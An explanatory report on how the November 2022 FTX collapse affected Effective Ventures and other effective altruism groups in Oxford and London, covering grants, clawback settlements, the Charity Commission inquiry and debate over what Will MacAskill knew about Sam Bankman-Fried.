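# How the FTX collapse affected effective altruism in Oxford and London, November 2022 to 2023

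## Effective Ventures, FTX and the events of November 2022

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. It developed largely in Oxford from about 2010. By 2022 one of its biggest backers was Sam Bankman-Fried, the American founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Within days, charities in Oxford and London lost the money they had counted on from him, and those that had already received some faced the possibility of having to return it.

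### A movement with Oxford roots

The Oxford philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were among the movement's founders. Much of its early work involved comparing charities that fight poverty and disease, and asking people to pledge part of their income to the best of them. Another early idea was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job to donate more. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance because of this idea.

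The same habit of comparing causes led part of the movement to focus on artificial intelligence. These members argued that a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent any later generations from being born, so even slightly reducing the chance of one could be worth more than a large and certain benefit today. They thought advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe if people built systems more capable than themselves and could not control what those systems pursued. Few funders were paying for research on how to prevent that (the field known as AI safety), so an extra pound might achieve a lot.

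Much of this rests on guesswork about probabilities, and Kahn described the catastrophes as speculative. He also reported critics' moral objection that this reasoning excuses bad conduct now for the sake of a good outcome later. That objection got much more attention after FTX failed.

Effective altruism's philosophers were based in Oxford, as was the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and supports its student groups, also had its main office in the city. The donors and government departments were in London, an hour away by train, along with the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

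### One charity, a dozen projects

Several of the best-known groups in British effective altruism were legally part of one charity. In 2011 the people behind 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which runs the movement's giving pledge, set up the Centre for Effective Altruism to house both. Other projects joined over the following decade. By late 2022 the charity was called Effective Ventures, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" referred to just one of its projects. Press reports that November often still used the old name for the whole charity, which makes some of them hard to follow.

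Effective Ventures was in fact two charities: Effective Ventures Foundation in Britain (EV UK) and a sister charity in the United States (EV US). Each had its own board. In November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects between them. Besides CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Longview, these included:

- the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does policy research;
- BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on subjects such as AI safety;
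- EA Funds, which makes grants, many of them small;
- the Forethought Foundation, which supports academic research;
- Asterisk, a magazine;
- Non-Trivial, a programme for school students;
- Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that served as a conference venue.

This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. The charity holds the bank account, employs the staff and signs the contracts, and the project gets charitable status and a payroll without setting up its own organisation. This is a sensible way to start small, but Effective Ventures was no longer small, and its management had not kept pace. Neither charity had a chief executive. Volunteer trustees took decisions normally left to a full-time executive, and split their time across all the projects. The British projects shared one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, and EV US had no full-time counterpart. The boards had no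 policy for what should happen if one project ran out of money or brought bad publicity on the others.

This could affect even a project with no link to FTX. Suppose FTX gives $5 million to project A, which spends it on conferences, and then FTX goes bankrupt and its new managers want the money back. They cannot sue project A because it is not a legal entity, so they sue the charity. The charity also employs the staff of project B, whose donors may have no connection to FTX. Rules that tie a donation to its stated purpose give project B some protection, but if the charity becomes insolvent, project B still loses its employer and its bank account.

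Regulators also deal with the legal entity. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an investigation in December 2022, and its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), concerns EV UK as a whole. Donors could see the problem as well. More than a year after the collapse, Zachary Robinson, then head of EV US, was still assuring them that new gifts would not go towards FTX claims. He did so in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), which announced that both charities had settled.

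Kahn found that the British charity, which listed £23 million in assets in June 2021, had already named the loss of major donors and damage to its reputation as significant risks in its official filings. Its remedies were better financial forecasting and more discussion of public relations in staff meetings.

### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave money through several bodies, of which the FTX Future Fund mattered most in Oxford and London. The fund, an arm of the FTX Foundation, opened in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. According to Kahn, the total awarded had reached $160 million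 by 1 September.

AI received 76 of those first 262 awards, more than any other field, but only $20 million, about 15% of the money. Projects to build up effective altruism itself got $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe got $30 million. So the typical AI grant was fairly small, and many went to individuals, for example to pay for a few months of a researcher's salary or a student's summer project.

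Part of the reason is how the fund worked. It gave more than a hundred outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and it usually approved or rejected their suggestions within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues counted 168 grants made this way, worth $31 million, and 25 chosen by the fund's own staff, worth $73 million. The speed was deliberate, as the fund said its aim for the year was to test new ways of giving money away at scale. Its early assessment of regranting was enthusiastic.

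According to an archived copy of the fund's grant list, its large British awards included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, to make its own grants on subjects such as nuclear weapons policy, and $13.94 million to CEA for conferences, student groups and online resources. Both were Effective Ventures projects, so its two charities were awarded almost $29 million between them. The fund also pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, an Oxford-based publisher of statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems. Smaller awards included $700,000 for Giving What We Can, $380,000 for the Cambridge researcher Gabriel Recchia to train a language model to find flaws in other models' arguments, and $50,000 for a student to take a master's degree at the London School of Economics.

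The grants on that list were promises, and their outcomes varied widely. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, told Kahn that the trustees had rejected the $7.5 million offer after checks on the funder, and that the organisation had received nothing. Accounts that count this money among British losses are therefore wrong. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 award. None of it had arrived when FTX failed, according to Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

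Robinson reported that Effective Ventures' British and American charities, EV UK and EV US, received $26,786,503 from FTX and its foundation during 2022, all of which they later repaid. The Charity Commission's figures put EV UK's share at about $4.2 million, so roughly five-sixths of the money went to EV US. A commenter who had read the court papers said in *Habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the movement's online forum, that most of the American share was for CEA and Longview. The $26.8 million is less than the CEA and Longview awards combined, and it also had to cover other projects. Several million dollars of those two awards therefore never arrived, unless Longview also received FTX money by another route.

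### The two trustees

Two members of EV UK's board also had roles on the FTX side. The Charity Commission did not name them, but described one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. They were Nick Beckstead and Will MacAskill respectively. (Press reports usually called Beckstead the head of the Future Fund. He led that too.)

Although MacAskill was an unpaid adviser, he was one of the five people who signed the June update, which describes the fund's grants in the first person plural. The overlap also extended beyond the EV UK board. Kahn noted that Longview, which received $15 million from the fund, listed both men as advisers on its website. Such an overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it meant that two of Effective Ventures' trustees had to stay out of the discussion when the organisation suddenly had to decide how to treat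 money from FTX.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX's customers lost confidence in the exchange and rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them. According to a federal appeals court's later summary of the evidence, Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' money on property, political donations and investments while assuring them that it was safe.

The Future Fund's staff resigned before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The five people who had signed the June update, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, announced their resignations on the movement's online forum. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments, and that they had basic doubts about the legitimacy of the businesses that funded it.

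Sources differ by a day on when the Future Fund team quit. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, gave Thursday 10 November, while Howcroft gave 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. The time difference between America and Britain may explain the discrepancy.

In 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon that week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). In September he asked the US Supreme Court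 to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### How clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property forms an estate, and the people running the estate try to recover as much as they can for creditors. That can include money the company paid out before it failed, and a demand for its return is called a clawback.

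Grantees could face a clawback claim without having done anything wrong. If FTX was already insolvent when it gave a charity $1 million, its customers had $1 million less to share, and FTX had received nothing of equivalent value in return. A claim on that basis does not require the charity to have known about the fraud. Having spent the money on good work does not help the charity much either, since the work did not benefit FTX's creditors.

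Howcroft reported that payments made within 90 days of the 11 November filing could be subject to clawback. That period began on 13 August 2022, after the fund had announced its first 262 awards. But the 90-day rule mainly concerns payments to existing creditors. Separate rules on fraudulent transfers, which can cover gifts from an insolvent company, reach back two years under federal law and often further under state law, so grants from the spring of 2022 were also at risk.

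Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that a separate limit gave the estate two years from the bankruptcy, until November 2024, to file claims. The estate used most of that time, and Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reported a new settlement with a charity on 31 October 2024.

In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. The request did not mention the Future Fund, and FTX would not tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy. By April, about a dozen grantees with awards of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted Felger. None of those Felger had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. People with much smaller grants also had to decide whether to return the money, and often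 they were already spending it on rent.

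## What the Charity Commission, the settlement and the internal investigation established

While small grantees were deciding whether to return their grants, Effective Ventures had to answer to both the Charity Commission and the FTX estate. It also hired lawyers to find out what its people had known.

### The inquiry

Charities in England and Wales are expected to report serious incidents to the Charity Commission at once, including any that put their reputation or a significant amount of their money at risk. EV UK filed such a report on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It told the Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and connected bodies, and that two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The Commission asked for more detail, and the trustees replied on 2 December that they had excluded both men from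 all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, which gave it the power to demand documents and answers from the charity and from others. Such an inquiry can end with no action, but the Commission can also issue a formal warning, appoint a manager or replace trustees. It announced the inquiry in January 2023 and said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that point. In response, Effective Ventures (2023) said the Commission had confirmed that the charity met its duty to report the incident. It also said the charity did not rely on FTX money for its future operations.

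The Charity Commission examined how much risk the charity's assets faced and whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect them. It also examined how well the trustees governed the charity, including how they handled relationships with funders and conflicts of interest. The inquiry grew after the trustees filed a second incident report on 12 February 2023, about a safeguarding incident involving a trustee that happened before that person joined the board. The Commission gave the charity formal guidance on 3 January 2024 and published its findings on 22 May 2024, seventeen months after opening the inquiry.

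The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets. They had ringfenced the FTX money so that no project could spend it, and had obtained a defence against a money laundering charge. Anyone who handles property they suspect comes from crime risks committing an offence. They can avoid that risk by first telling the National Crime Agency what they suspect and what they want to do, and getting its consent. The agency's consent does not establish that the money came from a lawful source.

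The Commission was more critical of the charity's governance. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, EV UK did not require people joining its board to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Its governing document had rules for managing conflicts, but nobody trained trustees or staff to recognise them or told them how to raise them. The Commission also found it was not always clear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation.

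The charity's financial management had a similar weakness. EV UK had financial policies but did not follow or regularly review them as it grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022, when it was already a large charity. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) put its income at £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 and £55.7 million in the following year.

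Even so, the Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX Foundation's money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. An investigator has fewer records to check when a charity does not ask its trustees to declare conflicts. But the Commission used its legal powers several times to get information from the trustees and third parties, which makes its finding more reliable than the charity's own assurance. The Charity Commission (2024) said in its press release only that the inquiry had seen no evidence, while Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing".

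The trustees' investigation of the safeguarding incident found no wider pattern. The Commission thought the trustees' revised policies were broadly in line with its guidance but could be more robust, and it advised the trustees on how to improve them. It imposed no sanction on the charity.

The Commission did not mention in its report that EV UK had filed its accounts late. According to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns*, the charity filed its accounts for the year to June 2022 on 6 October 2023, 159 days after they were due. For almost eleven months after FTX failed, the newest accounts on the public register showed a charity about a third of the size.

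### Two charities, two repayments

EV UK returned $4,246,503.16 to the FTX estate. Its trustees took independent legal advice, agreed the terms and told the Commission afterwards. In exchange, the estate released EV UK from all possible claims, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

The British repayment is far smaller than the $26,786,503 that Robinson announced in December 2023 because that total also included the repayment by EV US, which the Commission does not regulate. The two figures are consistent, though Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether they contradicted each other when the Commission's report came out five months after the announcement. Subtracting the British repayment from Robinson's total leaves $22.54 million for EV US. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable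 Donations* (Cameron, 2023) confirms this amount, reporting that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with EV US.

EV UK told the Commission in November 2022 that it held £3.3 million plus $300,000, and Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) recorded a settlement cost of £3,340,021. A change in the exchange rate explains the apparent $300,000 gap between these figures. In November 2022 a pound was worth about $1.19, so the ringfenced money came to roughly $4.2 million. The accounts used a rate of about $1.27, at which $4.2 million is about £3.3 million. EV UK had therefore set aside nearly all the money it later repaid.

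The repayments covered only money that EV US received in 2022. It had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018, according to the commenter on Habryka's thread who had read the court papers. The estate gave up its claim to this earlier money. The commenter thought it would have been hard to recover, because the 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy and it was less clear that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was already insolvent when they were made. In the commenter's view, EV US probably had no good defence for the 2022 money, so it paid that back in full and got the older claims dropped. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits the terms of the settlement.

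In the same court papers, the estate's lawyers wrote that suing many of those who had received smaller sums through EV US would not be worth the cost.

It is only partly clear who paid for the settlements. In *EV updates*, Robinson said that all the money had either come from FTX or been allocated with the knowledge and support of its original donor. He also promised that no project would have to contribute. He did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest remaining funder.

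### Reform, then closure

Robinson gave a franker account of the charities' finances in October 2024, when he was also running the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote that in 2022 some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect they were spending the charities' general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. He called the episode embarrassing and a clear mistake.

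He did not say how much they had overspent. One possible example is the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for school students for which FTX had given $2.5 million to EV US. Effective Ventures used unrestricted funds to cover a £1.4 million deficit that Atlas left in the British accounts, although the deficit may have had other causes.

Robinson also wrote that the charities had been in a financial crisis because they had counted on millions more from FTX over the coming years. This is hard to reconcile with the January 2023 statement that EV UK did not rely on FTX money. Both could be true, since the statement covered only the British charity and its future operations, but a donor who read it at the time would hardly have guessed that projects had been spending grants before they arrived.

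The first reform was to appoint people to run the charities full-time. EV UK made Howie Lempel its interim chief executive on 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Robinson took the same job at EV US in January 2023. They brought in full-time lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and required projects to keep a minimum reserve. The two charities also became more independent of each other. Until December 2022, EV UK had been the sole member of EV US, which in effect made EV US its subsidiary.

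Another reform was to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson doubted that this would have exposed FTX. The screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it can miss a fraudster who hasn't been caught. He thought that detecting this fraud would have required at least an expert audit of FTX's books. A less formal change, which might have made more difference, was that the charities became more willing to turn down donors whose character they doubted, even without evidence of a crime. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result.

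EV UK now keeps a register of conflicts of interest, asks trustees to declare any at the start of every board meeting and trains new trustees on the subject. These measures address most of what the Commission criticised, though Robinson said the charities had made their reforms without waiting for its recommendations.

EV UK's board still overlaps with its funders. One of its three trustees, Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its grants to the charity's projects, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Open Philanthropy gave EV UK £7.1 million that year, 63% of the grants and donations it received. The charity discloses the overlap and has rules for handling it.

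In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and eventually close the charity. EV US did the same. Robinson said that most of the projects wanted to leave and that separation would stop one project's legal or financial trouble from spreading to the rest. The projects also differed in how much risk they would accept, which made it hard to set one policy for all. During the crisis, for instance, some wanted to speak publicly about FTX, while others had nothing to gain from it and would have shared the legal risk.

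Some readers suspected that the Commission had pushed for the break-up. Rob Gledhill, who became EV UK's chief executive in January 2024, said in the comments on *EV updates* that the Commission had not encouraged the move and that the charity was not responding to anything it expected the Commission to do.

Robinson had predicted the process would take one to two years, but it has taken longer. Longview and BlueDot Impact left EV UK in February 2024, Giving What We Can in August and the Centre for the Governance of AI in November. The Forethought Foundation, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial followed between February and April 2025. Only CEA and EA Funds remained, and they were due to merge in July 2025. In accounts signed on 29 January 2026, the trustees expected to finish the separations within the coming year. They now planned to close the charity "in 2026 or beyond". Civil Society's *Historic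 manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) pointed out that this was a year later than their original date.

The charity is closing even though its trustees described its finances as satisfactory and it still had £10 million in cash in June 2025. Its income had fallen, though, to £12.1 million in that financial year from £31.7 million the year before.

### What the lawyers looked for

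Soon after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Robinson later said the charities did so because they needed to know the facts in case the estate sued, wanted to show the Commission that they were being proactive, and had to find out whether anyone in an influential position had been involved in wrongdoing.

The investigation was led by Jason Halperin, who had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor in the office that brought the case against Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages. The investigation ended in September 2023. Legal fees for it and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting staff time.

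Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud. Robinson announced this on 13 December 2023, and Halperin (2023) confirmed it the next day. Halperin also pointed to Bankman-Fried's trial, where three former colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

The charities did not publish a report. Robinson said that publishing one could reveal what people had told the lawyers in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers private. Outsiders therefore cannot see what Mintz asked or what else it learned, and have to rely on a firm that the charities chose and paid. This makes the trial testimony important, because it was public and under oath, and came from people with no obvious reason to protect a charity in Oxford. The evidence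 is good on the narrow question of who knew about the fraud.

Many people in the movement wanted to know more. Rebecca Kagan, a former Effective Ventures trustee, called for an external investigation into mistakes in the movement's relationship with FTX, and for its findings to be published. She believed that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person.

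In July 2024 an anonymous forum post, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, argued this at length. The writer thought it very unlikely that any leader had known about the fraud or should have foreseen it, but asked what leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct after a bitter dispute at Alameda in 2018, and what checks Effective Ventures had made before it took his money. The writer also asked who had seen a warning posted in a private group chat for the movement's leaders in July 2022 and later reported by the *New Yorker*. According to the warning, someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. Two years later, the writer noted, no leader had publicly acknowledged the warning except to deny having seen it.

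In October 2024, Robinson argued against a further investigation. Courts and journalists had already uncovered much, he wrote, and anything new would have to come from people who risked lawsuits or public criticism if they talked. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out details, and a vague report would not restore anyone's trust. He also expected sceptics to distrust an investigator from inside the movement, and doubted that an outsider would understand it well enough. He acknowledged that he might be underestimating the chance of success, but thought there were better uses for the money.

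His point about cooperation is serious, because a private investigator cannot force anyone to talk, and the Commission, which could demand answers, was asking about other things. His doubt about outsiders is less convincing, because the charities had just relied on an outside law firm to clear their own staff. On confidentiality, the post also quoted Rob Bensinger, another forum writer, who argued that an investigator could publish the broad course of events and many of the details while still protecting innocent people. Some of the smaller questions could be answered without a $750,000 investigation. For example, the members of one group chat could say who read a message in July 2022 and what they did about it.

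Even if a trustee read that message and took no action, Mintz's conclusion would stand, because hearing a rumour of an investigation is different from knowing about a fraud. The Commission's conclusion would also stand, because the Commission examined conflicts of interest and how the trustees protected the charity's money after FTX failed. Neither body published a view on whether the movement's leaders should have been more suspicious of Bankman-Fried while he was giving them money.

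## What Will MacAskill and others said, and who left the boards

That question has no official answer, so outsiders have to rely on what the people involved have said. MacAskill spoke about FTX on the day of the bankruptcy, then said very little about it in public for seventeen months.

### The statement of 11 November

*A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022) began as a Twitter thread, which MacAskill copied to the movement's forum the next day. Relying on press reports, he thought it more likely than not that FTX's senior leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, which FTX's terms of service prohibited. He wrote that he had been in touch with the Future Fund's staff but with no one else at FTX, except to send a short email resigning as an adviser.

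MacAskill wrote that if the reports of fraud were right, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said he would apologise if new information cleared them. Bankman-Fried's good name had come partly from ideas that MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and MacAskill wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

MacAskill also said that any clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He cited warnings published before the collapse in his own book *What We Owe the Future*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and CEA's guiding principles, though these don't show how seriously people took the warnings. Ryan Carey, a forum writer, later argued that Bankman-Fried held an extreme version of the movement's own ideas,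 and that this reasoning helped motivate the fraud. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill accepted some blame for how he had presented those ideas. He wrote that people often took effective altruism to mean that only wellbeing matters, and that he had corrected them as an afterthought when he should have made ordinary moral rules part of the message.

Within two hours of the forum post, readers were asking for facts. Milan Griffes wanted to know whether MacAskill had been Bankman-Fried's mentor, what checks he had made on FTX before advising the Future Fund, and whether he had known about a 2018 dispute over Bankman-Fried's leadership of Alameda. Tobias Häberli asked why MacAskill had tried to connect Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, for a possible investment of up to $15 billion. Lorenzo Buonanno thought some of this unfair, since professional investors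 who could have made billions by spotting the fraud had missed it too. That is a good answer to the question about FTX's finances, but a weaker one to questions about Bankman-Fried's character, because MacAskill had known him for about a decade.

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation published in March 2023, dates the meeting to 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. By about 2017 Bankman-Fried was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours, according to the anonymously written *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*. He also worked for CEA for about two months just before he founded Alameda, and sat on CEA's board until 2019.

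MacAskill often praised Bankman-Fried in public. An employee of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, compiled a list of these remarks. In one interview MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on a couple of issues, but added that Bankman-Fried was less cautious than he was. In a forum post he praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla. He also told an interviewer that he had once worried that people who took lucrative jobs to donate would lose their ideals. He said this did not seem to be happening, and named Bankman-Fried as the biggest success story.

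MacAskill wrote in 2024 that he had believed all this. He had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine others, and asked why they lived there. Nishad Singh, one of the colleagues who later pleaded guilty, told him it was almost the only place that would attract staff from America. MacAskill found this credible, especially because FTX's offices there were strange and cramped.

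MacAskill's explanation for introducing Bankman-Fried to Musk is less satisfactory. He said that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a way to make more money to give away, and that he himself only wanted to let the two men talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to donate at least half of his huge fortune. But in messages released in a lawsuit and quoted by TIME, Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

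### Why he then said so little

MacAskill drafted a blog post and replies to questions from the forum soon after the collapse, but his personal legal advisers firmly opposed publishing them. They objected on general grounds, having seen many people regret talking about ongoing cases. They expected things to be clearer by January 2023, but the date kept getting later.

By March MacAskill felt ready to speak and had written another post, but Mintz, which was still investigating, objected that reading his version of events might change what witnesses told its investigators. He recalled the firm saying that the draft was a borderline case for whether it would consider resigning if he published. Effective Ventures generally deferred to Mintz but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge the objection. He declined to answer TIME's questions that month, citing the investigation.

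By December 2023 Mintz had finished and the charities had settled with the FTX estate. MacAskill then travelled for two months and waited another month for the podcaster Sam Harris to be free. The legal reasons explain most of the delay, but not the last few months. MacAskill wrote that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been, and wished he had assumed from the start that everything would take years.

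Others at Effective Ventures were also restricted in what they could say. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees of its two charities needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. The charities relaxed this rule in late December and again in February 2023. After that, staff needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX.

Robinson, who joined after the policy began, explained the reasons for it in October 2024. Lawyers had repeatedly warned that public statements were risky, and a careless remark by one project could expose all the others to a lawsuit. The charities also did not know all the facts. Even working out how much FTX money they held took time, because it was spread across two charities and some had been promised but never paid. Britain and America also have different rules on which conversations with lawyers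 stay private, so the charities were unsure what they could safely tell their own staff.

He thought the policy had seriously damaged the movement's efforts to understand what had happened, and had reduced trust in its leaders. Even at the time, the executives had been fairly confident that it was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers, they often found the advice was broader than necessary, but they seldom had time to do this. Some staff were confused or scared and kept quiet even after the rules changed. Two trustees had planned to explain the policy publicly, but both resigned soon afterwards.

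Robinson also thought the policy might have protected people from undeserved lawsuits and settlements, and he remained very unsure whether it had been a mistake. The question seems hard to settle, since nobody knows which lawsuits would have followed without it.

Replying to MacAskill, a forum commenter named Jason thought that silence was clearly in the personal interest of anyone who had advised the Future Fund. He thought it less clear that a charity should follow its lawyers' advice to stay silent, because they would give little weight to its members' trust. He also said that organisations that go quiet during a scandal usually remove the people closest to it, whether or not they are to blame, to show that they take it seriously. Effective Ventures stayed quiet but kept Beckstead and MacAskill on its boards for most of the following year.

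### What MacAskill had heard about Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been running CEA. Effective altruists provided its early money and most of its staff. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers offered to buy him out if he would resign as chief executive. He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

In a document prepared for that meeting and obtained by TIME, the managers accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. Four people familiar with the conversations said at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. TIME's sources said Beckstead and Karnofsky had also received warnings. In an email TIME reviewed, a senior figure in the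 movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor".

None of the former employees claimed to have reported a specific crime or to have foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after these employees had left. An early Alameda employee wrote in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda.

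MacAskill gave his account in April 2024, in his forum post and on podcasts including Clearer Thinking. He disagreed with TIME's sources on several points.

| | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When he heard | Some warnings came in the weeks before the April 2018 meeting | He heard about the dispute only afterwards |
| The complaints | Dishonesty, a broken promise about ownership, unethical conduct, weak financial controls | Recklessness, little interest in management, handling conflict badly, doubling down to avoid a lower return |
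| Relationships with subordinates | People told him about these repeatedly | In mid-2022 he heard of one relationship with someone at early Alameda, and nothing bad about it |
| A call with Mac Aulay in late 2018 | He took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her, according to her friend Naia Bouscal | It was heated but about something else, and Mac Aulay later told him she did not think he had meant to intimidate her |
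| Bankman-Fried's exit from CEA's board in 2019 | Leaders had been debating his place on the board, and CEA held an internal investigation | The board was starting to reform itself, and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down |

MacAskill said he had believed the people who left Alameda, who thought it would fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions and attracted leading investors, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He thought many of them had reached the same conclusion. During 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, recommended grants for it or accepted its money. Some traded on FTX or kept a large part of their savings there. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried before the collapse.

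A commenter called huw objected that this evidence was worthless, because staying friendly with FTX meant staying close to its money. The objection is fair for people who took grants or jobs, but much weaker for people who kept their savings on the exchange, since nobody leaves savings with a firm they expect to steal them. Still, those deposits show only that they thought FTX was safe, which they could have believed even if they thought its founder was a liar.

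Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment checked a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate. Ben West, one of those who left, also gave it some support. He checked the agenda for the 2018 meeting and found no mention of an allegation, often repeated since, that Bankman-Fried had hidden $4 million of misplaced money from investors. West himself complained that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who never prepared for meetings and played video games during them.

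The more serious objection is that MacAskill listed complaints about Bankman-Fried's competence and appetite for risk, but none about his honesty. A forum user asked him whether he had heard ethical complaints, and he did not reply under the post. Three months later, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* noted that MacAskill had never denied hearing them. It also quoted a report by the news site Semafor that CEA's trustees, who included MacAskill, had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and taken no action.

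MacAskill could also have seen the ethical complaint in a reply to his own first statement. On 13 November 2022, Mac Aulay's husband wrote there that she and many others had left Alameda at least partly because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics. Together with TIME's four sources and the emails, this makes it likely that MacAskill heard complaints about honesty in 2018 or 2019. He may well have discounted them for the reasons he gives. Mac Aulay had been through internal disputes at CEA that led some leaders to distrust her. But a firm's later profits, while a reason to doubt a prediction that it will fail, are very little evidence of whether its founder lies.

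All these accounts have weaknesses as evidence. TIME's sources were mostly anonymous, and they described conversations from four or five years earlier, knowing that FTX had since collapsed. MacAskill spoke under the threat of lawsuits, which he compared to walking through a minefield, and he had his own reputation to protect. Documents from the time are better evidence of what people were saying, although the managers who accused Bankman-Fried of lying were trying to remove him.

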